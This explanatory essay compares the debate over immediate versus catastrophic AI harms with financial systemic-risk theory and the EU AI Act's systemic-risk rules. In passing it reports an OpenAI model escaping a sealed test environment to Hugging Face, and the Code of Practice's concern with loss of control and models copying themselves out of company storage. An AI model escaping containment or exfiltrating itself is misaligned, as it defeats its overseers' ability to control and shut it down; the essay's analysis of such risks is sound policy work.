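# AI as a "Systemic Risk", and the Case for Putting Immediate Harms First

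## The two disputes and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people, and some of those who build them think later systems could kill everyone. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what to call the gravest of these dangers and which harms to deal with first. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses the term "systemic risk" for the gravest dangers from the most capable AI models, a phrase taken from the regulation of banks and markets. Many researchers think the harms AI is causing now should be dealt with before catastrophes that may never happen.

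People often argue about two disputes as if they were one. The dispute over classification is about whether "systemic" is the right word for AI's dangers. In finance, the word roughly describes a failure that spreads from one institution to others until the whole system stops working. The dispute over priority is about whether immediate harms should come before hypothetical catastrophes.

A person can say yes to either question and no to the other. A bank supervisor might fear that lenders will hand their decisions to the same few AI models, so that one error hits all of them at once. She thinks "systemic" is the right word, and that preventing such a crash matters more than policing deepfakes, although no such crash has happened. A lawyer might have a client who spent a night in jail because face-recognition software misidentified him. The lawyer wants wrongful arrests dealt with before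 any hypothetical catastrophe, but he thinks "systemic" is the wrong word because one wrongful arrest does not cause the next.

So settling one dispute does not settle the other. If the EU borrowed the term "systemic risk" badly from finance, that has no bearing on whether a terrorist could make a virus with the help of AI.

### General-purpose models

Much of the argument concerns general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It is general-purpose if it can do many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. The same model may explain the French Revolution to a student, draft a contract and answer complaints from a shop's customers, and a flaw in it can affect all three uses. A program that only reads mammograms is not general-purpose. The lawyer's face-recognition software isn't either, so some of the best-known immediate harms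 come from systems to which the EU does not apply the phrase "systemic risk".

The strongest models of late 2026 work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, write and run code, and use websites and other software for many steps without a person directing each one. They can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a working day, and they do research at a level that until recently only specialists reached. For example, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says AI found errors in his new book and in the sources it cited. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) describes a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that was supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment but found a way out to the data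 platform Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blames the company because, she says, the test ran without the usual safeguards against hacking and engineers had left a route to the internet open by mistake.

### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The dispute over priority took its present public form within about ten weeks in 2023. It began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The letter called on AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has since gathered 31,810 signatures. Its best-known passage includes questions about propaganda and the automation of jobs, as well as whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

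The letter's notes cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its four listed authors, who work on the ethics of AI, objected to the letter. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) contrasted "hypothetical risks" with "actual harms" in a joint reply of 31 March, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They named three kinds of harm already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

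They also wrote, too strongly, that the letter addressed none of these. The letter includes a question about machine-made propaganda and calls for watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal Gebru and colleagues say they support. But it does not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

A one-sentence statement released on 30 May described the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited computer scientists alive, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the same release that the world also had to grapple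 with immediate risks.

Even then, the camps were not clearly divided. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, signed the pause letter in March but not the extinction statement in May.

The dispute resumed on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects what his colleagues added that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,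 meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tend to worry more. Hubinger's post drew 37 million views. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day that the 10% figure was "not unreasonable".

The replies came quickly and took different positions. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks, and thought that superintelligence would presumably arrive at some point. He rejected the claim of extinction by 2030 because nobody had explained how a hostile superintelligence would actually kill everyone. Timnit Gebru, interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) after winning a Right Livelihood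 Award, called the claims of existential risk overblown and said that what was really happening was "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules on itself to its own advantage. Mollick told Mills that "obviously" people should worry about the apocalypse, but that the worry was crowding out everything else. Marcus and Mollick could both support putting immediate harms first, but they would mean different things by it. Marcus thinks the probability of extinction is tiny, at least for this decade, while Mollick mostly does not address the probability and objects to how people divide their attention.

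### Risk, harm and catastrophe

Some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. The AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a "combination" of how likely a harm is to occur and how severe it would be. By this definition, a meteor strike on Paris is a small risk despite its severity because it is so unlikely, and bicycle theft in Amsterdam is a considerable risk because it is so common, even though the harm is minor.

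The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

With roughly eight billion people alive, Hubinger's 10% comes to 800 million expected deaths. Even if his figure is 100,000 times too high and the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is still 8,000 deaths. This is why telling people who worry about extinction that it is unlikely rarely persuades them. But the calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Ball complains that no interviewer seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his figure, and even VandeHei and Allen, who think it reckless to ignore the warnings, call them "impossible to validate or appraise". The legal definition requires only a "combination" of probability and severity, so a person can accept it and still refuse to multiply the two when one is a guess.

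An immediate harm is one that AI systems in use are already causing. Discrimination in hiring, sexual deepfakes and wrongful arrests are standard examples, and Ball adds fraud and breaches of artists' copyright. The escape of OpenAI's model to Hugging Face is harder to classify. It has already happened, but those who cite it as a warning care less about the damage it did than about what a stronger model might do in the same position. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, for example, he pointed to this episode. It is best to treat the escape as a small immediate harm that may also be evidence about a future one, though Ball thinks it is not good evidence.

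Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large loss of life or damage that does not end humanity's future. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A virus that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt. The distinction depends on whether humanity can recover, which could be very hard to tell at the time of the disaster.

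Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define "existential". Toby Ord includes the permanent collapse of civilisation and irreversible dystopias. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to reserve the term for extinction because the public debate about AI is mostly about extinction. They describe the debate fairly, but their definition would exclude a world dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself permanent, since it might leave billions of people alive. Ord's definition is better because it includes such a case.

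Few people in the quarrel are this careful. Swoboda and colleagues document loose usage on both sides:

- Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves in her book *Unmasking AI* between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without marking where one kind of harm ends and another begins.
- Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as if they were the same thing.
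- Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in an article of 2023.
- A survey of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and co-authors uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without separating them.

In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks lists "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, alongside misinformation, although humanity's loss of power to machines is usually the central step in extinction scenarios.

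The difference between the two words matters because a reader who treats them as equivalent will think Marcus has answered both forecasts. He objects that nobody has shown how a superintelligence would kill every human being. This is a serious objection to a forecast of extinction, but it has almost no force against a forecast of ten million deaths, because that many people could die without anyone hunting down the survivors.

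### Three contrasts in one slogan

In practice, "immediate harms first" combines three contrasts that can vary independently, though it sounds like a statement about time alone. The contrasts are when the harm occurs (immediate or future), how good the evidence for it is (certain or speculative), and how much damage it does (small or large). Gebru and colleagues' distinction between "actual" and "hypothetical" harms is mainly about evidence. The 2023 extinction statement relies on the size of the harm. Gomez combined time and evidence in contrasting existential threats with "immediate" and "tangible" ones.

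Many AI harms fit neither side of the familiar division between harms that are immediate, certain and small and harms that are future, speculative and large.

| Case | When | Evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl | Now | Strong | One victim, gravely hurt |
| AI-written propaganda that swings a national election | Possibly now | Weak: the texts exist, but their effect on votes is hard to measure | Large |
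| A faulty update to next year's customer-service chatbot | Future | Strong: software updates often have faults | Small |
| Upheaval in the job market | Mostly future | Fairly strong, in Mollick's view | Large |
| A pandemic from a virus that someone designed with AI | Future, perhaps near | In dispute | Very large |

Jobs fit the slogan least well. Mollick counts the effect on work among the things that are "already going to happen", and complains that talk of doom draws attention away from it. But this harm has not happened yet, so if he is right to want it near the top of the list, the reason must be that it is likely and large, since it cannot be that it is immediate. Hubinger wants attention for extinction on the same two grounds.

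Propaganda is the opposite case. People who put immediate harms first because they are happening now will want action on it at once, but those who do so because the evidence is solid should hesitate. The evidence that such propaganda changes results may be no firmer than the evidence for some of the catastrophes.

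## What systemic risk means in finance

People fear the failure of a bank more than the failure of a shoe shop, partly because, according to Kaufman (1996), in *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*, bank failures may spread "in domino fashion" and bring down sound banks along with bad ones. A shoe shop usually gains customers when a neighbouring one closes, but a bank's closure may lead depositors at nearby banks to withdraw their money. The risk of failures spreading in this way is the older meaning of "systemic risk", and critics of the AI Act such as Stout (2024), in *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, compare the Act's definition with it.

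### From bank runs to 2008

A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only a little as cash, often less than 5%. If enough depositors want their money on the same day, even a bank with good loans cannot pay them all. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) treats such bank runs as the classic example of systemic risk. After the stock market crash of October 1929, Americans rushed to turn their deposits into cash, and from 1930 to 1933 about 2,000 banks failed each year.

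Economists still disagree about how many of those banks failed because others had. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of the failures to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that finds most banks failed for reasons of their own. *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) takes the second view and points out that most of the failed banks were small. In 1933, the worst year, 28% of banks failed, but they held only 12% of deposits.

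Foreign-exchange trading later revealed another way for one bank's failure to harm others. In 1974 the German authorities closed the bank Herstatt at the end of the German working day. Other banks had already paid it German marks, but the dollars it owed them in return did not arrive in New York, where the working day had hours left. No other bank failed as a result, but bankers still call this danger "Herstatt risk".

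The Bank for International Settlements' *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), known as the Lamfalussy Report after the committee's chairman, defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution fails or runs short of cash, cannot pay its debts on time, and so causes others to fail or run short too. The committee was studying netting, in which banks cancel out their debts to each other and pay only the difference. If one bank owes another 100 and is owed 90, only 10 has to change hands. Netting among many banks could cut the value of payments by 80% or more. But the committee warned that if one central body stood between all the banks, the risks would concentrate there. Such an arrangement could therefore make the system as a whole more fragile even if it made each bank safer.

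In 1998 the danger came from a hedge fund (a lightly regulated private investment fund) rather than a bank. The American fund Long-Term Capital Management lost hundreds of millions of dollars after Russia defaulted on its bonds, and nearly defaulted itself. The Federal Reserve feared that every firm with a contract with the fund would sell at once, prices would collapse and some credit markets would stop working for days, so it brokered a settlement of the fund's debts. Schwarcz takes this as evidence that systemic risk can spread through markets as well as institutions.

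*CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2016) traces the financial crisis of 2007–09 from investment vehicles outside the regular banks to commercial banks, and from there to investment banks and hedge funds. Around the time the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, banks stopped lending to each other. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 220 papers, includes one explanation, which is that a bank might know whether its own borrowers were in trouble, but not whether its borrowers' borrowers were. In a lecture after the crisis, Schwarcz (2010) argued that failing markets had triggered it, and that rules aimed only at institutions would miss the next one. The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to oversee the financial system as a whole.

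### Three definitions

Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" rather than breakdowns in its parts. They say the evidence for it is that most or all of the parts fall together. Their definition is broad enough to fit an electricity grid. A writer in the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls the definition probably the best published so far but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For example, it is hard to tell whether the 2007 run on the British bank Northern Rock put the financial system at risk of a breakdown or was only the near-collapse of one bank.

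Schwarcz defines systemic risk more narrowly, as the risk that a shock, such as the failure of a market or an institution, sets off a chain of further failures or of heavy losses to financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to get. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) credits him with a different wording, "a series of successive losses along a chain", but he was quoting Kaufman, as one of three definitions he found inconsistent with one another. Unlike Schwarcz's own definition, Kaufman's wording leaves out the effect of those losses on people who need to borrow.

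The third definition comes from European Union law. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board, defines systemic risk in Article 2(c) as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the working of the EU's internal market. A 2019 amendment clarified that the economy in question may be that of a single member state.

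| Definition | What fails | How the failure spreads | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | An entire system | Not specified, but the parts fall together | Breakdown of the system |
| Schwarcz | A chain of markets or institutions, or their finances | One failure or loss triggers the next | Capital costs more or is harder to get |
| European Union, Article 2(c) | The financial system, at least in part | Not specified | Serious harm to the economy and the internal market |

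Suppose hackers shut down a country's payment system for a week. Shops cannot take cards and employers cannot pay wages, but no bank fails and none loses much money. This is clearly systemic under the EU's definition. It is probably systemic under Kaufman and Scott's too, if the system is taken to be payments. It is not systemic under Schwarcz's unless the stoppage starts a chain of failures or losses. The EU's definition covers more cases because it does not require the damage to spread in a particular way, but this also makes it less useful to a supervisor who wants to know where to look.

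### Contagion and common exposure

Failure can reach many banks in two ways. The first is contagion, in which one bank's failure causes the next. Suppose four banks, A, B, C and D, each have capital of 5. Capital is the owners' stake, and a bank can lose that much and still repay everyone it owes. B has lent 8 to A, C has lent 7 to B, and D has lent 4 to C, and lenders recover nothing from a failed bank. Then A makes disastrous investments and fails.

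| Bank | Capital | Loss on its loan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | None (its own investments ruin it) | Fails |
| B | 5 | 8, lent to A | Fails |
| C | 5 | 7, lent to B | Fails |
| D | 5 | 4, lent to C | Survives with capital of 1 |

Only A invested badly, and C may never have dealt with A. Kaufman and Scott explain that the chain continues only while each loss is larger than the capital of the bank that suffers it. It stops at D because D had lent less than its capital.

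The result depends heavily on assuming that nobody recovers anything. B loses 8 and has capital of 5, so its remaining assets are 3 short of what it owes. If B's administrators could sell those assets at full value, without rushing, C would lose at most 3 and survive. C loses its whole 7 only if the assets become nearly worthless in a panic, or stay frozen for so long that C runs out of cash first.

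Real chains seem to be rare for this reason. Kaufman and Scott report a simulation by the economist Craig Furfine, who used actual lending between American banks in early 1998. He assumed that lenders would lose 40% of what a failed bank owed them, which is well above average loss rates even in the crises of the 1930s and 1980s. The failure of the largest borrower then brought down only two to six other banks, with less than 1% of all bank assets. (At that rate B would lose 3.2, and the chain in the example would end before it began.)

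They make a similar point about Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank when it failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it, and the government protected all of them. Congressional staff calculated that without that protection, a loss of 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the estimated loss, would have made 27 banks insolvent, while a loss of 10 cents would have made none insolvent.

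Five years before the 2008 crisis, Kaufman and Scott concluded that banking seems no less stable with little regulation than with more. That conclusion looks mistaken in hindsight, but they also found that trouble at one bank spread almost exclusively to banks with the same or similar investments, which fits the crisis well.

The second way banks can fail together is through common exposure. In this example, the same four banks have no loans to one another, and each instead owns 60 of mortgages in the same city. House prices slump and the mortgages lose a tenth of their value. Each bank loses 6 and all four fail, including D, which survived the chain. They failed together because they had all invested in the same city's mortgages, not because one bank's failure caused another's.

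Benoit and colleagues give a formal way to tell the two apart:

Cov(πᵢ, πⱼ | εₛ = 0) > 0

πᵢ and πⱼ are the returns of two banks, and εₛ is a shock to the risk they share, such as house prices. Cov is covariance, which is above zero when two things tend to rise and fall together. The condition holds if the banks' returns still move together when there is no shock to the shared risk, and the banks' separate shocks are independent of each other. It holds for the chain of loans but not for the mortgages, because nothing links the four banks unless house prices slump.

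In practice, common exposure often turns into contagion. Suppose each bank loses only 4 in the slump, so all four survive with capital of 1. To rebuild their cushions, they all sell mortgages at once. The sales push prices down, each bank loses another 2, and all four fail. Adrian and Brunnermeier judge that indirect effects like this one are larger than those of direct contracts between institutions. Information can do similar damage. When one bank reports a large loss, depositors may pull their money out of every bank that resembles it and only later work out which ones were sound.

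Size alone does not make a loss systemic. Suppose 10,000 unconnected bakeries, garages and hairdressers each lose 1 in the same year, for their own reasons. Their losses total 10,000, while the loans that go bad in the four-bank chain total 19. But if each firm can absorb its loss, none fails, and people can still buy bread and get their cars repaired. Schwarcz cites the view that the failure of the hedge fund Amaranth posed little systemic risk because its losses fell in a small and isolated market. He warns against using "systemic" as a political label for any large financial failure.

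### How finance measures it

The most common measure of risk in finance, value at risk (VaR), treats each institution on its own. If a bank's weekly VaR at the 99% level is 20%, then in 99 weeks out of 100 it loses no more than 20% of its value. This tells a supervisor how risky the bank is for its owners, but not how much trouble the rest of the system is likely to be in when the bank is in trouble. Adrian and Brunnermeier designed a measure called delta-CoVaR to fill that gap. The "Co" stands for "conditional":

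ΔCoVaR(i) = CoVaR(system | Xᵢ = VaR₉₉(i)) − CoVaR(system | Xᵢ = VaR₅₀(i))

- Xᵢ is the loss of institution i over a week, as a percentage of its stock-market value.
- VaR₉₉(i) is the loss that institution i exceeds in only one week out of 100. It stands for distress.
- VaR₅₀(i) is its loss in a median week.
- CoVaR(system | …) is the value at risk of the whole financial system, also at the 99% level here, given that institution i is in the state described after the bar.

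Suppose that when a certain bank has a median week, the system's value at risk is 4%. When the bank is in distress, the figure is 10%. The bank's delta-CoVaR is then 6 percentage points. To estimate it, Adrian and Brunnermeier fit a line that relates the bank's losses to the system's worst outcomes instead of its average ones, a method called quantile regression. The formula then becomes:

ΔCoVaR(i) = β × (VaR₉₉(i) − VaR₅₀(i))

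The slope of the line, β, is how much the system's value at risk rises for each extra point the bank loses. If β is 0.3 and the bank's loss is 20% in distress and zero at the median, the result is again 6 points.

This takes a lot of data. Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly share returns from 1971 to 2013 for 1,823 American banks, brokers, insurers and real estate companies, each with at least 260 weeks of returns. They added quarterly balance sheets and seven market indicators, such as the volatility of share prices and the gap between the interest rates on risky and safe bonds. Even over 42 years, disasters are scarce by definition, and the 99% level corresponds to the worst 22 weeks.

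Delta-CoVaR is also directional. A venture capital firm will probably suffer badly in a financial crisis, but its delta-CoVaR is low because most of its bad weeks come from its particular investments and so are weak evidence of trouble in the wider system.

Delta-CoVaR does not show causation. A bank can score highly because its failure would damage others or because it holds the same assets as everyone else. Adrian and Brunnermeier accept this and count it as an advantage. If a supervisor splits one dangerous bank into ten identical small ones, each keeps the original's score in percentage terms, because the ten would still fail together. They call such banks "systemic as a herd". A forward-looking version, calculated with data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the delta-CoVaR that appeared in the crisis. That makes it useful as a warning, but they advise regulators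 against making the measure a target or using it to set taxes.

Benoit and colleagues are more doubtful. They find that several popular measures, including delta-CoVaR, largely track ordinary market risk, the tendency of a bank's shares to fall when the stock market falls. One of the researchers told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2016) that no method yet captured all the risk in a system, and that much of the data needed to build one was unavailable.

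### A strict test

Even in finance, which has decades of theory and long records of prices, the concept remains imprecise. Benoit and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers have long since worked out the main mechanisms of systemic risk, despite the common complaint that it is hard to define but "you know it when you see it". The examples above support them. Economists can explain how a chain of loans or a shared bet brings banks down, but they cannot reliably measure how close a real system is to either kind of failure.

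Taylor argues in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* that a clear definition of systemic risk would limit bailouts, because a government would have no reason to rescue a firm whose failure did not meet the definition. Without one, almost any large firm can claim its collapse would be systemic.

The three definitions and two mechanisms suggest a short test. A risk is systemic in the strict sense if the person who calls it systemic can point to all of the following:

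1. **A named system.** It must be clear which system is in danger, such as a country's banks or its payment network.
2. **A way of spreading.** Failure must be able to reach many parts of the system, either because one part brings down the next or because the parts share the same weakness.
3. **A loss of function.** The system must be at risk of no longer doing its job, such as providing credit or moving money.

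The first requirement distinguishes systemic risk from contagion alone. If A, B, C and D are the only banks in a small country, the chain of failures leaves people with one weakened bank and very little credit, so the risk of such a chain is systemic. If the country has 4,000 other healthy banks, the same chain is still contagion, but the banking system keeps working.

The third requirement separates systemic risk from "systematic" risk, the risk of a general market fall that investors cannot avoid by spreading their money across different investments. In an ordinary downturn, nearly everyone loses money for the same reason, but people can still buy, sell and borrow.

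The test for systemic risk does not measure severity. Smoking kills millions of people a year but fails the test, because one smoker's cancer does not cause the next and the deaths do not bring any particular system to a halt. A day-long failure of a country's payment network could pass even if it killed nobody.

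## How the EU AI Act uses the term

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk starts from the AI model, while the EU's definition in finance starts from the financial system and what its disruption would do to the economy. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording, which lawmakers have not changed since 2024.

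### Article 3(65), part by part

A risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it comes from something that only the most advanced models can do. If a new model could talk a biology student through making a dangerous virus, and no earlier model could, that risk would meet this definition. Spam does not, because models have written passable spam for years and a better model changes little. Sexual deepfakes probably do not either, despite the grave harm they do, because small image generators can make them.

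Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models on the EU market, in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute. Newer models have since overtaken o3, though its own capabilities have not changed. The European Commission accepts this moving standard in a question-and-answer page, which describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact.

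The significant impact on the EU market can come from the model's reach or from its harmful effects, whether on people's health and safety, on their fundamental rights, on public security or on society as a whole. A model could qualify by reach alone if it were built into half of Europe's office software. Even a model with a few hundred users could qualify if one of them might use it to black out a city. The effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the definition covers both present and future harms without giving either priority. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, which helps explain why the definition treats even a blackout as an impact on the market.

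The value chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to their customers. Suppose a software firm builds a program for pharmacists on a model that sometimes misreads the doses on prescriptions, and 3,000 pharmacies buy the program. The error reaches all of them without spreading from one pharmacy to another, which is called common exposure when it happens to banks.

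The student's virus is harder to fit under the clause because it would spread from person to person, not along the value chain. Perhaps the dangerous ability spreads along the chain instead, since anyone using a product built on the model might get the same help. But under the Code of Practice's reading of the clause, the impact itself must spread, which makes the fit worse. The Code still includes biological attacks in the first item on its list of risks.

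Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives examples of systemic risks. The list on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page includes major accidents, help with weapons, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. The final item is the risk that one event leads to "a chain reaction" that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community, and it is the only one that sounds much like systemic risk in finance.

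### How a model gets the label

The Act attaches duties to models rather than to risks, so in practice it matters which models count as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

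There is also a shortcut. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

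| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes, just |
| 600 billion, of which 40 billion work on each token | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

A larger model does not always face the stricter rules. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. But the 70-billion-parameter model crosses it because it is trained for longer, and the 600-billion-parameter model stays well below it because the estimate counts only the parameters used for each token.

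Under Recital 111, the total also includes the computation used to fine-tune the model after the main training run and to produce synthetic training data. If the developer of the 100-billion model uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for fine-tuning, the total comes to 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

A developer can contest the systemic-risk label. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. For example, an expensive training run might have gone wrong and produced a model weaker than those competitors released two years earlier. The developer has to prove this, and the model keeps the label if the Commission is not persuaded.

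The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the legal text, lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users, among other criteria. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Under Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model can qualify through either high capabilities or significant impact due to its reach. So the Commission could designate the 100-billion model even without fine-tuning if enough companies relied on it. The developer could ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

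The definition of high-impact capabilities adjusts automatically as the most advanced models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold stays fixed unless it is amended. As developers use more computation, more models will cross it, including some that are far from the most advanced. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The text of 27 July 2026 still had the original number.

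### High-risk systems

In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" is a separate category from "systemic risk", not a milder grade of it. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, policing or keeping a machine safe. It classifies a model as having systemic risk because of the model's capabilities or reach, regardless of what people use it for.

| Case | High-risk system? | Model with systemic risk? |
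|---|---|---|
| A small program that ranks job applicants | Yes | No |
| One of the most advanced models, writing birthday poems | No | Yes |
| A hiring tool that runs on one of the most advanced models | Yes, the tool | Yes, the model underneath |

In the last case, two companies may have separate duties. The maker of the tool must address bias against applicants, for instance, while the developer of the model must address systemic risks. The face-recognition software that led to the jailing of the lawyer's client belongs in the high-risk category, not the systemic-risk one, however many people it misidentifies.

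### What developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models need a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also document each model, unless it has no systemic risk and they release it under a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives in full. The developer must:

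- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties are too general for a developer to know which dangers to test for, so independent experts wrote a more detailed voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for finding a model's systemic risks.

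The process in Appendix 1 starts with five types of risk from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The broad range of examples includes major accidents, discrimination, environmental harm, the concentration of power, the welfare of non-human beings, and sexual images made of people without their consent.

The developer draws up a list of such risks and then considers which of them are systemic. There are three essential characteristics, which repeat the definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale along the value chain. Six more characteristics contribute to the judgement without being essential:

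- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can strike faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

The Code puts chain reactions on this list, not among the essential characteristics, so a developer following it can judge an AI risk to be systemic even if no chain reaction is involved. Schwarcz's definition of systemic risk in finance requires a chain of failures or losses.

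Whatever else the developer finds, it must always assess four specified risks.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help that makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
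| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do |

This distinction is the closest the Code comes to setting priorities. A developer must examine loss of control even if it thinks the idea absurd. It must consider discrimination only as a candidate risk, and can drop it on the ground that weaker models discriminate too. But the four required risks are not all hypothetical, since harmful manipulation could include existing kinds of propaganda if the most advanced models made them much more persuasive.

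Before releasing a new model, a company that has signed the Code writes a safety framework, in which it sets levels of risk, lists the safeguards each level requires, and estimates when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the release. For each systemic risk, the company then works out the pathways by which the risk might turn into harm (Samwald and colleagues call this "systemic risk modelling"), tests the model, and estimates the risk. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

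The company writes the criteria for that judgement itself, but it must justify them and give an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the company must also send the office a report on the model before release.

The Code is more concrete about security. Samwald and colleagues have in mind outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They also count AI models as possible insider threats, because a model might copy itself out of the company's storage. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because thieves would gain little by stealing it.

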